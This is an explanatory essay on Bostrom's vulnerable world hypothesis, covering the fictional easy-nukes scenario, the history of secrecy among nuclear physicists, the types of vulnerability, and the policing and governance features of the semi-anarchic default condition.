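# The easy-nukes thought experiment and the semi-anarchic default condition

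## What the vulnerable world hypothesis claims

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that, if technology keeps developing, humanity will eventually gain a capability that makes the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world by then polices and governs itself far more tightly than it does now. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, named the idea and gave it its standard form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). His best-known illustration is "easy nukes", an imagined history in which anyone can build a nuclear bomb out of glass, metal and a battery. He calls the present world order, with its patchy policing and weak international institutions, the semi-anarchic default condition.

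### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. White balls are beneficial. Gray balls do moderate harm or mix harm with benefit, and he classes nuclear weapons, as they actually turned out, as gray. A black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default" destroys the civilization that invents it. People have so far drawn mostly white balls and a fair number of gray ones, and Bostrom thinks the total effect on human life has been overwhelmingly good, though he is less sure about the effect on animals, given factory farming. Nobody has drawn a black ball, which he attributes to luck because he sees no sign that societies have been especially careful about what they invent.

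People cannot put a ball back in the urn once they have drawn it. A government may ban a technology, and a society may even forget how to make it, but the facts of nature that make it possible remain for others to discover. Bostrom describes the present strategy as hoping that the urn holds no black ball.

Bostrom defines a black ball as a technology that destroys the civilization that invents it. European ships and weapons ruined many indigenous societies in the Americas and Australia, and their effect on those societies was much like that of a black ball, but humanity as a whole survived. Bostrom uses "technology" broadly, to include scientific ideas, institutional designs and ideologies as well as machines.

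The urn metaphor is misleading in some ways, as Bostrom admits. In the plain version, the color of each ball comes as a complete surprise, which would make it pointless to steer research away from danger. So he suggests that the balls might have textures that hint at their color, that elastic might tie some of them together so that one drags out others, and that a jostling crowd is reaching in. The color of a ball also depends partly on which balls came out before it. An engineered virus that would wreck a world without vaccines might do far less damage in a world that could produce a new vaccine within weeks. The words "by default" allow for this, since whether a technology destroys its inventors depends on what else they have and how they organize themselves.

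### Earlier versions of the worry

The idea that destructive power might pass from governments to individuals was already familiar in 2019. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had raised it in Wired magazine nearly two decades earlier. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) compared the weapons of the twentieth century with what he expected from genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Building a nuclear bomb required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons tended to require large-scale programs. Joy expected the newer technologies to require only knowledge, without large facilities or rare materials, and he called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He thought self-replication made the danger worse, because an engineered organism or a microscopic robot can copy itself, whereas a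 bomb goes off only once.

Joy also made the point about the urn. He wrote that ideas cannot go back in their box because anyone can copy them, whereas somebody has to mine and refine uranium. He also saw that the danger depends on which people have which skills. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, killed three people with his bombs over 17 years, and Joy remarked that everyone was lucky he was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist. That remark anticipates much of Bostrom's argument. Joy's forecasts with specific dates have held up less well. He thought a breakthrough to molecular assemblers, machines that would build things atom by atom, was quite likely within 20 years, but it had not happened by the end of 2020.

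The astronomer Martin Rees followed with a book, *Our Final Hour* (2003), whose subtitle lists terror, error and environmental disaster as threats to humankind's future. The shortest version is a quip by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that was circulating well before Bostrom's paper. It parodies Moore's law, the observation that computer chips improve at a steady exponential rate. According to "Moore's Law of Mad Science", the minimum IQ needed to destroy the Earth drops by one point every eighteen months. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky calls this a "serious-joke" and cautions that even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict when the disaster would happen, because nobody knows what the minimum IQ is today.

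Bostrom cites none of the three, so it is hard to tell how much they influenced him, though he and Joy both cite Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, a 1986 book on nanotechnology. Bostrom's claim is about technology in general, whereas Joy warned about particular technologies. Bostrom also argues that the danger depends on the political order in place when an invention arrives.

### The hypothesis, phrase by phrase

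Bostrom first puts the hypothesis loosely, as the claim that the urn contains at least one black ball. His exact version is a conditional. If technological development continues, people will at some point attain a set of capabilities "that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilization has by then "sufficiently" left the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

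- limited capacity for preventive policing, which means stopping a forbidden act before it happens;
- limited capacity for global governance;
- diverse motivations across a large population of actors, including a few who would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

The phrase "at some point" sets no date, so a quiet century or any number of failed predictions about particular inventions would count for little against the hypothesis. This makes it a much safer claim than Joy's forecast, but also much harder to test. The danger doesn't have to last, either. Bostrom speaks of vulnerabilities opening and closing, and a single opening of the kind in the easy-nukes case is enough to make the hypothesis true. In that case, the vulnerability opens when somebody discovers the easy method, and it closes when protection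 becomes reasonably affordable or when people lose the technical means to build the bombs. If neither happens, the world stays vulnerable for good.

Bostrom gives no number for "extremely likely", though in looser statements he writes "almost certainly". This is the probability of devastation *given* that people have the capabilities and the world order has not changed enough. Someone could accept the hypothesis and still think devastation improbable overall, for instance because they expected the world order to change in time. Bostrom also does not specify a period over which to add up the risk. A constant risk of 1 per cent a year comes to about 95 per cent over three centuries, so some fairly undramatic dangers would qualify over a long enough period. His examples suggest he means something faster. In one, five semi-skilled people working for a year could make a pathogen that kills billions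 from a single release, and he expects that civilization would probably fall within a few years.

"Sufficiently" is the vaguest of the three words. If it only means "enough to prevent the devastation", its clause adds almost nothing, because any danger goes away once people have done enough about it. Bostrom is more specific in an informal gloss, where he says that escape would take "quite extraordinary and historically unprecedented degrees" of preventive policing, global governance or both. How much of each depends on the vulnerability. He uses "stabilization" to mean changing the default condition enough that a vulnerability does not lead to catastrophe. Under the informal gloss, the hypothesis could well be false, as it would be if ordinary police work, ordinary diplomacy and protective technology were enough to keep devastation from becoming extremely likely, whatever people went on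 to invent.

### How much harm counts as devastation

Bostrom defines devastation as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts for more than a decade. Fifteen per cent is roughly 1.2 billion people today, and more than double the share of humanity killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. The economic threshold is also well beyond past experience. Even the Great Depression probably cut world output by no more than 15 per cent, and the world economy made up most of the loss well within a decade.

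These figures fall far short of extinction. Bostrom chose them because he wants to know whether staying in the default condition would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to the drastic changes needed to leave it, and a catastrophe could be that bad without killing everyone. He suggests that even people who deeply distrust government surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. Someone who values national sovereignty might likewise prefer a world government to a nuclear holocaust.

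He also describes a stricter variant, the existential-risk vulnerable world hypothesis, which replaces devastation with existential catastrophe, meaning the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or permanent damage to its future potential. The strict version implies the ordinary one, but not the reverse. The destruction of several hundred cities could devastate civilization and still leave billions of people alive, with some prospect of rebuilding. An argument that easy nukes would devastate civilization therefore needs a further step to show that they would cause an existential catastrophe.

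### What Bostrom leaves open

Bostrom does not mainly aim to show that the hypothesis is true. He regards that as an open question, but thinks that on the available evidence it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. By his account, the hypothesis gives a reason for stronger policing and governance, and the strength of that reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He gives no estimate of that probability, so the paper leaves open how strong the reason is.

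He does not predict doom either. The hypothesis is about what happens if development continues *and* the default condition persists, so a world with a black ball ahead of it could still come through by changing one or the other. (He has little hope of a general halt to invention, which he considers unrealistic and, if it were permanent, a catastrophe in itself.)

Bostrom holds that a *general* ability to survive black balls would require greatly expanded preventive policing and global governance. For inventions that would let individuals cause mass destruction, he takes this to mean real-time surveillance of the whole world, in some cases already running before the invention arrives. He declines to judge whether such a system would be right, all things considered. He calls the hypothesis a *pro tanto* reason in favor of it, meaning one that counts for something but that other reasons may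 outweigh. He lists some of those other reasons, such as that mass surveillance could help despots, but does not weigh them.

### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities by the way in which the damage comes about, and he names each type after an imagined case.

A **Type-1 vulnerability ("easy nukes")** is a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, in the default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The danger comes from the number of people who gain the power to destroy.

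In a **Type-2a ("safe first strike")** vulnerability, powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilization and have incentives to do it. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which each superpower could easily track the other's missile submarines and neither could detect a launch in time to respond. Whichever side struck first would suffer comparatively little damage, so each would be afraid to wait.

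In a **Type-2b vulnerability ("worse global warming")**, a great many actors each have an incentive to do a little harm, and the combined effect devastates civilization, although no single actor can do much. The example is a climate several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than the real one, where ordinary economic activity would cause 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of three.

In a **Type-0 vulnerability ("surprising strangelets")**, a technology carries a hidden risk, and its discoverers devastate civilization by accident. In the example, a physics experiment sets off a process that converts ordinary matter into an exotic form called strange matter and destroys the planet. Physicists who have analyzed this possibility consider the chance negligible, but Bostrom worries that such an analysis could contain a mistake. He cites the 1954 Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test as a precedent.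 Its scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons, give or take 2, but the actual yield was 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute nothing.

The border between Type-0 and Type-2a is not always obvious. An accident counts as Type-0 only if the key actors would have caused it even if they had been fully coordinated, because they had misjudged the risk. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not, but Bostrom asks what would have happened if they had left a 1 per cent chance, with ten more years of study needed to settle the matter. The leaders of the Manhattan Project might have gone ahead anyway, for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. Bostrom would classify the resulting disaster as Type-2a, because rivalry would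 have driven the decision.

Both kinds of Type-2 vulnerability arise from motives that most people share, such as fear of attack or the wish to save money. Type-1 vulnerability depends on rarer motives, because only someone with very unusual values would blow up a city despite great harm to himself. If one in a million of those able to launch a nuclear first strike would choose to, there would be little cause for alarm as long as only a handful of actors had the ability. If everyone on Earth had it, about 8,000 people would choose to strike.

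## The easy-nukes scenario, step by step

Bostrom starts the story from a real event. In September 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who had left Germany soon after Hitler took power, was in London and read a report of a speech by Lord Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time. Rutherford had called the idea of getting useful energy out of atoms "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk. As Szilard (1968) recalled in *Reminiscences*, he was crossing the road at Southampton Row when he saw how it might work. If the atoms of some element split when they absorbed a neutron (one of the uncharged particles in an atomic nucleus) and each gave off two neutrons, then in a large enough lump of that element each split would cause more splits, and the reaction would keep itself going.

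Szilard did not know which element would do this. His first candidate, beryllium, did not work, and other scientists discovered the splitting, or fission, of uranium in December 1938. Bostrom imagines different physics, in which Szilard realizes that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, arranged in a particular way, will make a nuclear bomb. No real arrangement of these objects does this.

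### Silence among the physicists

The imagined Szilard sees at once that he has to keep his discovery secret. The real one thought much the same about chain reactions. He had read *The World Set Free*, a novel by H. G. Wells in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities, and when he applied for a patent on chain reactions in 1934 he assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it from becoming public. (It would not have helped a bomb-maker much. Szilard wrote it without knowing about fission, and a good deal of the physics in it was wrong.)

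*Scientists with a secret*, by the historian Spencer Weart (1976), describes what happened next. In 1935 Szilard proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists found the idea of scientific secrecy alien. They also thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. Szilard tried again in New York in early 1939, after the news of fission. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" Fermi considered a chain reaction a remote possibility, by which he meant about 10 per cent. His colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10 per cent was not remote if it meant that they might die of it.

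The push for secrecy came mostly from refugees. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, American-born physicists were so unused to military work that they hardly realized what needed doing. By early April 1939, Szilard and his friends had persuaded Niels Bohr, several American laboratories and two prominent British physicists to support delaying publication. They still needed the agreement of Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris, which had already published the finding that fission releases neutrons, but the team refused to hold back its next paper. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle. His team also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia, and they risked losing credit and funding if somebody else published first. When the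 paper appeared on 22 April, with an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, scientists in Britain and Germany took the matter to their governments.

In the imagined history, Bostrom gives Szilard a dilemma: few colleagues will agree to stop publishing unless he explains why the work is dangerous, but explaining it spreads the dangerous knowledge. The real Szilard chose to explain, and his letter to Joliot in February 1939 mentioned both chain reactions and bombs. This carried little risk, because knowing that a uranium bomb might be possible still left someone years of work and an enormous industrial effort away from having one. In the easy-nukes world, the same explanation would give people almost everything they needed to know to make a bomb.

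Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He distinguishes data hazards, such as a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon, from idea hazards, where the general idea is enough for a capable developer to work out the rest. With easy nukes, the general idea leaves hardly anything to work out, so an idea hazard is about as bad as a data hazard. An attention hazard arises when someone draws notice to a potent possibility, even one that is already in print. Clumsy secrecy can do this. In January 1939 a secretary at Columbia opened a telegram by mistake, and Szilard learned that it contained the words "Joliot's experiments secret". He guessed correctly that Joliot was working on fission, though the telegram may well have been about something else.

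Bostrom thinks Szilard is fighting a losing battle, and for easy nukes that is probably correct. In reality, efforts at secrecy failed in 1939 but had more success in 1940. That year Fermi, at his department head's request, withheld a measurement showing that carbon was suitable for use in a reactor. German scientists later mismeasured the same property and turned to a much scarcer material, which they never got enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's result could conceivably have changed the course of the war. In the summer of 1940 another physicist, Gregory Breit, persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists before printing them. Within a few weeks the committee had imposed complete censorship on American fission research, without government help.

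So scientists can keep quiet if they are frightened enough. But these scientists were trying to slow down a hostile government that would have needed years to build a bomb, and even a modest delay is valuable against such an opponent. The same delay would be worth much less if building a bomb took no industrial effort, unless somebody used the time to find a defense.

### Why one dissenter is enough

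Secrecy can also fail when everyone is careful and well-meaning. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, where any one of them can take some step alone. If the step is harmful, most of them will probably see that. But anyone can misjudge it, and the person who most overestimates the benefits is the one who acts.

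If each of N people independently has a probability p of misjudging a harmful step as a good one, the chance that at least one of them takes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose that publishing the easy-nukes secret would be a disaster, and that each physicist who works it out has a 1 per cent chance of honestly concluding the opposite. If ten physicists know the secret, the chance that somebody publishes it is about 10 per cent. With a hundred it is 63 per cent, and with five hundred it is over 99 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues work through a case in which each person has about a 16 per cent chance of getting it wrong. With four people, the chance that at least one of them does is about one half.

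The formula assumes that people make their errors independently. Physicists talk to one another and read the same newspapers, so their errors are correlated, which can help or hurt. By June 1940 the fall of France had alarmed nearly all of them at once, and this made Breit's scheme possible.

In one real case from the late 1970s, an American magazine, The Progressive, pieced together the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it, after the Department of Energy had gone to court over the article. The staff believed that secrecy left nuclear policy in the hands of a small elite, and that publishing was worth the risk of helping other countries build the weapon. Bostrom and colleagues also cite Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who saw in 1939 that a chain reaction might be possible and at first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he changed his mind and told colleagues. Bostrom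 and colleagues credit him with starting the British bomb project single-handed, which seems too strong. By Weart's account, the physicist George Thomson had already decided to warn the British government in the spring of 1939, after reading the French paper. If so, Rotblat's silence would not have kept the idea secret.

As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which someone who could act alone should hold back more than their own judgment suggests. The more people there are in the same position, the more each should hold back. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support the principle, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to defend people who act alone. That defense may be fair for most inventions, but with easy nukes, everyone who knew the secret would have to follow the principle, including people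 who had never heard of it. The principle also does not address other motives, and Bostrom expects some physics students to leak the secret just to impress their friends.

### Banning physics, then glass

In both the real history and Bostrom's scenario, Szilard goes to Albert Einstein, and they write to President Roosevelt. The real letter, dated 2 August 1939, reached the president that October, and Roosevelt appointed a committee. TheArticle's *How the Allies got the bomb first* describes its first meeting, where the army's representative suspected the émigrés of wanting public money for their private research and offered them $6,000 for graphite. As late as April 1940 the committee would do nothing about secrecy, and an admiral who was observing told the scientists to censor themselves if they thought it necessary. In Bostrom's scenario, the government's leaders accept the danger after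 some wrangling and are ready to take serious action.

In reality, the US government eventually launched the Manhattan Project to build the bomb before Germany did. With easy nukes, such a race would have little point, since the winner would have no monopoly. The government might instead ban nuclear physics outside a few secure laboratories. It couldn't tell the public why, because the explanation would give away the secret. Even if Congress and the Supreme Court went along, the authorities would have to close university physics departments and force out many of their staff and students. Bostrom imagines these people wondering what could justify such measures. Some would figure it out, and some of those would talk. Government employees would let things slip, and spies would take the secret abroad. In the unlikely event that nothing leaked from the United States, scientists in other countries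 would make the discovery independently.

A government could also try to confiscate the materials, but Bostrom thinks it would be no easier to win support for this than for closing the physics departments, at least until bombs had destroyed a few cities. Even then, the government could not get rid of metal, which nearly everything depends on. It could ban glass production and confiscate window panes, but broken glass would lie around the countryside for a long time. It could seize batteries and magnets, though some people would have hidden theirs. Meanwhile, nihilists, extortionists, people with grievances and people who were merely curious would go on destroying cities.

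Bostrom describes two endings. In the one he calls optimistic, governments keep some control. People have fled the cities and live without glass or electricity. The police raid homes, pay informants large rewards, and may execute on the spot anyone they catch with forbidden materials. This repression might eventually stop the bombs, but presumably too late to prevent what Bostrom's own economic test would count as the devastation of civilization.

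In the pessimistic ending, order breaks down completely, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons, and famine and disease follow. The collapse stops only when nobody can build a bomb any longer, even from the scrap of ruined cities.

Even then, people would be unlikely to forget what had destroyed their world, and they would pass the method down. Once their descendants could make sheet glass and generate electricity again, they could make bombs, so recovery would stall at roughly a nineteenth-century level of technology. If people did forget the method, they would rediscover it once they took up nuclear physics.

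### How much of this was luck

A real bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are very hard and expensive to produce. Bostrom counts this as luck, since nobody chose it. The physicists who published in 1939 did not know how hard a bomb would be. Joliot and Bohr thought one was many years off at best, but they wrongly assumed it would be made from tons of natural uranium. They could not have relied on their instincts to warn them if a bomb had been much easier to make.

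An explosion of that size need not be expensive, as the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) shows with some arithmetic in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. An explosion of one kilotonne, or a thousand tonnes of TNT, releases a little over 4 trillion joules. A kilowatt-hour of electricity is almost 4 million joules and costs roughly 5 cents wholesale, so a kilotonne's worth of electricity costs about $50,000. Actual weapons can be cheaper. One American thermonuclear bomb cost about $8,000 per kilotonne in 2023 dollars, by an estimate that includes research and testing. The Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion, so the price of energy explains almost none of the difficulty of building a bomb. Nor would it rule out an easier method if the laws of physics allowed one.

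Expert intuition is not much of a guide here either. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer at the end of the Second World War, predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off and said he spoke "as an expert in explosives". Leahy had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy.

Nielsen thinks the fact that nobody has stumbled on an easy way to cause disaster is weak evidence that none exists, because dangerous weapons usually come from directed searches. People have argued that if water could easily turn into ice-nine, the substance in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that freezes any water it touches, it would have done so by chance long ago, and nobody would be here to discuss it. Nielsen finds this reasonable up to a point. But water molecules can be arranged in so many ways that billions of years of random jostling have covered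 only a minute fraction of them, and someone who understands water well would not search at random.

The reply works better for complicated recipes than for simple ones. By 1933 people had switched on a great many light bulbs, each of which is a piece of metal inside glass with a current running through it. If almost any arrangement of glass, metal and battery produced a nuclear explosion, somebody would have found out by accident. Bostrom's recipe therefore needs to be specific enough that nobody had hit on it by chance, yet simple enough for anyone to follow.

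Recipes like that are conceivable. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium, each grain sealed in a thin inert coating. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would hardly know what fire was. But magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide, and an inhabitant who had learned enough chemistry could start a blaze that spread across the sands. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry. If it holds up, the inhabitants would be living in a vulnerable world without suspecting it, protected only by their ignorance.

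Bostrom's story assumes that there is an easy way to make a nuclear bomb, that enough people would use it, and that nobody finds a defense in time, so it is not evidence that such a method actually exists. It supports the more limited conclusion that people found out how hard the bomb was to make only by doing the research, and by then it was too late to choose not to know.

### If only states could build it

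The outcome depends heavily on how easy the bomb is to make. Suppose that in 1950 everyone learns that a bomb needs only a few kilograms of ordinary uranium, with no enrichment. That would remove the main obstacle to making one, but people would still need uranium, which comes from a limited number of mines, unlike the glass and batteries found in every house. Governments could keep uranium out of most individuals' hands by seizing the mines, banning nuclear power and making possession of the metal a serious crime.

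States would have access to the material, since there are sizable deposits in North America, the Soviet Union, China, India and Africa. Any government that wanted a bomb could probably have one, and occasionally a rebel army or one side in a civil war could too. The danger would come less from lone killers than from frightened governments, which is closer to Bostrom's Type-2a vulnerability. There might be fewer wars between states, but some of them would be nuclear.

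Delivery would also matter more. In 1950 no country had intercontinental missiles and few had long-range bombers, so a poor country's best option might be to smuggle a bomb into an enemy port. With dozens of possible culprits, the victim might not know whom to strike back at, so the threat of retaliation would be a much weaker deterrent. The great powers would have strong reasons to close their borders to most trade and to take control of any country with uranium deposits, perhaps by keeping their colonies.

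Such a world could be violent and oppressive, and it might lose a city every few years, but it would not necessarily collapse. Much would depend on whether the United States, the Soviet Union and China cooperated to keep uranium away from everyone else or gave bombs to their allies.

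## The semi-anarchic default condition and its three features

The main danger would be war between states if any government could build a nuclear bomb from ordinary uranium, but if anyone could build one from window glass, it would be individuals whom the police hadn't caught in time. Bostrom designed the semi-anarchic default condition to cover both weak global governance and weak preventive policing. It also includes a claim about what people want, which explains why anyone would exploit these weaknesses.

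### Making a crime virtually impossible

By Bostrom's definition, states have limited capacity for preventive policing if their real-time surveillance and interception are not reliable enough to make it "virtually impossible" for an individual or small group on their territory to carry out illegal acts, particularly acts that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly disfavor. A state that could stop people from destroying cities would have enough capacity for the purposes of his argument, even if it could not stop tax fraud.

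No state comes close to being able to reliably stop people from committing serious crimes. Bostrom gives the example of murder, which still happens even though states everywhere try to prevent it. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that there were about 458,000 homicides worldwide in 2021, or 52 an hour. Even Japan, which has one of the lowest homicide rates in the world, has a few hundred a year.

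Murder figures may overstate the gap, because a killer may need only a kitchen knife and a moment of anger, whereas even an easy bomb would take some preparation. Governments would also presumably try harder to save a city than one person. But some murderers kill knowing they will almost certainly be arrested, and some kill themselves afterwards. The threat of punishment does not stop these people, so the standard has to be prevention.

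How effective policing needs to be depends on how much damage a single attack can do. Suppose again that one person in a million would use the weapon, which makes about 8,000 people. Police who stopped 90 per cent of them would let 800 through, and police who stopped 99 per cent would let 80 through. With city-destroying bombs, that improvement could be enough to avoid devastation. With a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, even police who stopped 99.99 per cent of attempts would leave a 55 per cent chance that at least one got through, if each attempt had the same independent chance of success.

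To leave this part of the default condition, states would need to be able to intercept anybody who began preparing an act of mass destruction. Bostrom thinks it would be enough to have that capacity on standby. Whether this is feasible depends on how long the preparations take, how visible they are, and whether police can tell them apart from innocent activity. Preparations for easy nukes would be hard to tell apart, since anyone repairing a flashlight also handles glass, metal and a battery. Still, Bostrom sees states' ability to monitor their citizens in the physical world growing much faster than global governance. He is less sure about the digital world because of encryption.

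### Ozone, warheads and germs

Bostrom uses "limited capacity for global governance" to mean that the world has no "reliable mechanism" for solving global coordination problems and protecting global commons, particularly where vital national security interests are at stake. A coordination problem here is one where all countries would do better if they all held back, but each has a reason not to. Countries may still solve some of these problems, since a mechanism can work occasionally without being reliable.

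The best-known success is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations has ratified it, and together they have eliminated nearly 99 per cent of the substances it controls. In 2022, scientists expected the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066. The treaty has also survived cheating. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The cheating did some damage, but there was time to find and stop it, and emissions then fell.

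Nuclear disarmament has gone less well. The world's arsenals have shrunk from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000, but nine states still have nuclear weapons and none has joined the treaty that bans them. New START, which capped American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026. Bostrom considers this record significant because both superpowers accepted that the threat was real and could have saved a great deal of money by removing it. The United States alone spent about $9.3 trillion, in 2018 dollars, on the Cold War nuclear arms race. Companies could replace the ozone-destroying chemicals with substitutes, but a country that gives up its warheads has no comparable substitute if a rival secretly keeps some.

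The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors to check that states comply. The Soviet Union ran an enormous secret biological weapons program after joining it. Negotiators spent years on a system of inspections, which the United States rejected in 2001, and in December 2022 the member states set up a working group to revisit verification. The lack of inspectors is especially worrying for a technology that a small team could use, since a few hidden laboratories are much harder to find than a missile field.

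Bostrom requires less than the phrase "world government" suggests. The world must be able to prevent wars between great powers, suppress arms races in weapons of mass destruction, control potential black balls and manage the worst commons problems, but disputes over trade could continue. The mechanism also doesn't have to be legitimate. For the hypothesis, one superpower strong enough to impose a solution in an emergency would suffice. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critique discussed below, adds that strong governance of a single domain would not require a global government.

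### Greed, fear and the apocalyptic residual

The third feature is that a large population of individuals and states has a wide and "recognizably human" range of motives. Many care a good deal about money, power, status, comfort and convenience. A few belong to the "apocalyptic residual", actors who would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Ordinary self-interest could lead to catastrophe even if nobody wanted one. Bostrom imagines something almost anyone can do in private that saves them a fraction of their annual income, but that devastates civilization if half the world's people do it. He suspects that a saving of under 1 per cent would tempt half of them, judging by how little most people give to global charity. He allows, however, that people might sacrifice more to avoid causing harm than to do good.

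The "apocalyptic residual" is defined by what people would do, whatever their reasons, so despite its name it isn't limited to people who long for the end of the world. With easy nukes, an extortionist who blows up one city has not destroyed civilization and may not want to, but several hundred such people acting separately could destroy it. So who belongs to the residual depends partly on the technology.

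Catherine Brewer (2022), in *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, objects to putting all these people in one category. Governments can negotiate with a group that threatens destruction to get something else, and perhaps meet some of its demands. They cannot negotiate with a cult that wants destruction for its own sake, but Brewer expects such cults to be fewer and, other things equal, less capable. Her objection is fair for organized terrorists but weaker when anyone can build the weapon, because a government that gave in to one extortionist would soon face demands from others.

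A world without this feature is hard to picture, at least among individuals. Bostrom thinks only re-engineering human nature worldwide would shrink the residual enough to remove most of the danger from a Type-1 vulnerability. Among states, a smaller change might be enough, since nuclear rivals would have much less to fear from each other if they got along as well as Finland and Sweden do.

### Anarchy above and below the state

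Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" to mean that no authority stands above states to settle their disputes or enforce rules on them. The term does not imply chaos, since states can have orderly relations without a common ruler. Realists expect anarchy to make states rely on themselves and compete for security, liberals think trade and institutions can soften the competition, and constructivists such as Alexander Wendt argue that its effects depend on how states come to see one another.

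Bostrom tries to stay neutral between these schools. Unlike them, he treats anarchy as a matter of degree, which is why he says "semi-anarchic". A treaty with good inspectors makes the world a little less anarchic without putting anyone in charge. He also counts a lack of control "at the bottom", not only "at the top". A country with honest courts and competent police is not anarchic in any ordinary sense, but it can't prevent every murder, and the few it fails to prevent would matter far more if each murderer could destroy a city.

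A world can have one kind of anarchy without the other. A world with a single government and ordinary police would have no anarchy among states, but easy nukes would probably still destroy it. Two hundred states with perfect police could still fight a nuclear war with one another.

Nielsen remarks that the policing and governance features describe a civilization by what it lacks. Very different societies could therefore be in the default condition. He also doubts that "governance" or "diverse motivations" would have a clear meaning for beings very unlike humans, which is a problem for applying the hypothesis to intelligent species in general.

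### The argument in numbered premises

Bostrom presents easy nukes mostly as a story. As an argument, it goes roughly like this:

1. Someone discovers how one person can destroy a city using common materials.
2. The method becomes widely known, and governments cannot remove the materials in time.
3. At least several hundred people, spread over many cities, would use the method even at high cost to themselves.
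4. Police cannot stop nearly all of these people before they act.
5. Nobody finds an affordable defense in time.
6. The destruction of several hundred cities would devastate civilization.
7. Therefore devastation is extremely likely.

Brewer gives a shorter version with three premises: the information is sufficiently available, the means are sufficiently available, and the number of actors who want to cause a catastrophe is not zero. This version omits policing and defenses. "Not zero" is too weak a condition for easy nukes, where a catastrophe would take hundreds of willing people, though it is enough for a pathogen that needs only one person.

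The default condition enters the argument at premises 3 and 4. The argument would fail if nobody wanted to blow up a city, or if police everywhere could catch those who did. Global governance is not in the list of premises. If this world had a strong international authority but kept its ordinary police, every premise could still be true, and cities would still be destroyed.

Global governance matters indirectly, because police forces are national. Bostrom gives the example of a pathogen that could kill billions from one release. If a single state failed to control its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protected their privacy, everyone else would be exposed. He compares such a state, however well run in other ways, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. Other governments would need some way to make it act.

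The comparison is weaker for easy nukes. If police were nearly perfect everywhere except in one country of 50 million people, and one person in a million would use the bomb, that country would produce about 50 bombers. They could kill a great many people, at home and by smuggling bombs abroad, but they would destroy far fewer than several hundred cities unless would-be bombers from elsewhere moved there. One lax state would therefore cause a disaster with easy nukes, but not the devastation of civilization that it could cause in the pathogen case.

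In the safe-first-strike case, the danger comes almost entirely from weak global governance. Each superpower can destroy the other and is afraid to wait, so ordinary fear could lead either to attack, even without an apocalyptic leader. Perfect control over its own citizens would not help either government and might make matters worse, since Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and propagandizing their people. An effective global authority could order both sides to dismantle their weapons and send inspectors to verify this. Bostrom calls the solution "trivial" once such an authority exists, but creating one is difficult.

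### Is the hypothesis true by definition?

Different vulnerabilities depend on different features of the default condition, so no single reform counts as leaving it. Bostrom allows for this by saying that civilization must "sufficiently" exit it. If that means only "enough to prevent the devastation", the hypothesis is nearly true by definition.

The best reply is that the three features give a standard that does not depend on the outcome. Someone could find out whether police can make a widely condemned crime virtually impossible, or whether states have a reliable way to settle high-stakes disputes, without knowing whether a catastrophe was coming. The hypothesis is then that some future technology will require a large change in at least one of these respects. That claim could be false, though it remains somewhat vague because Bostrom never says how large the change must be.

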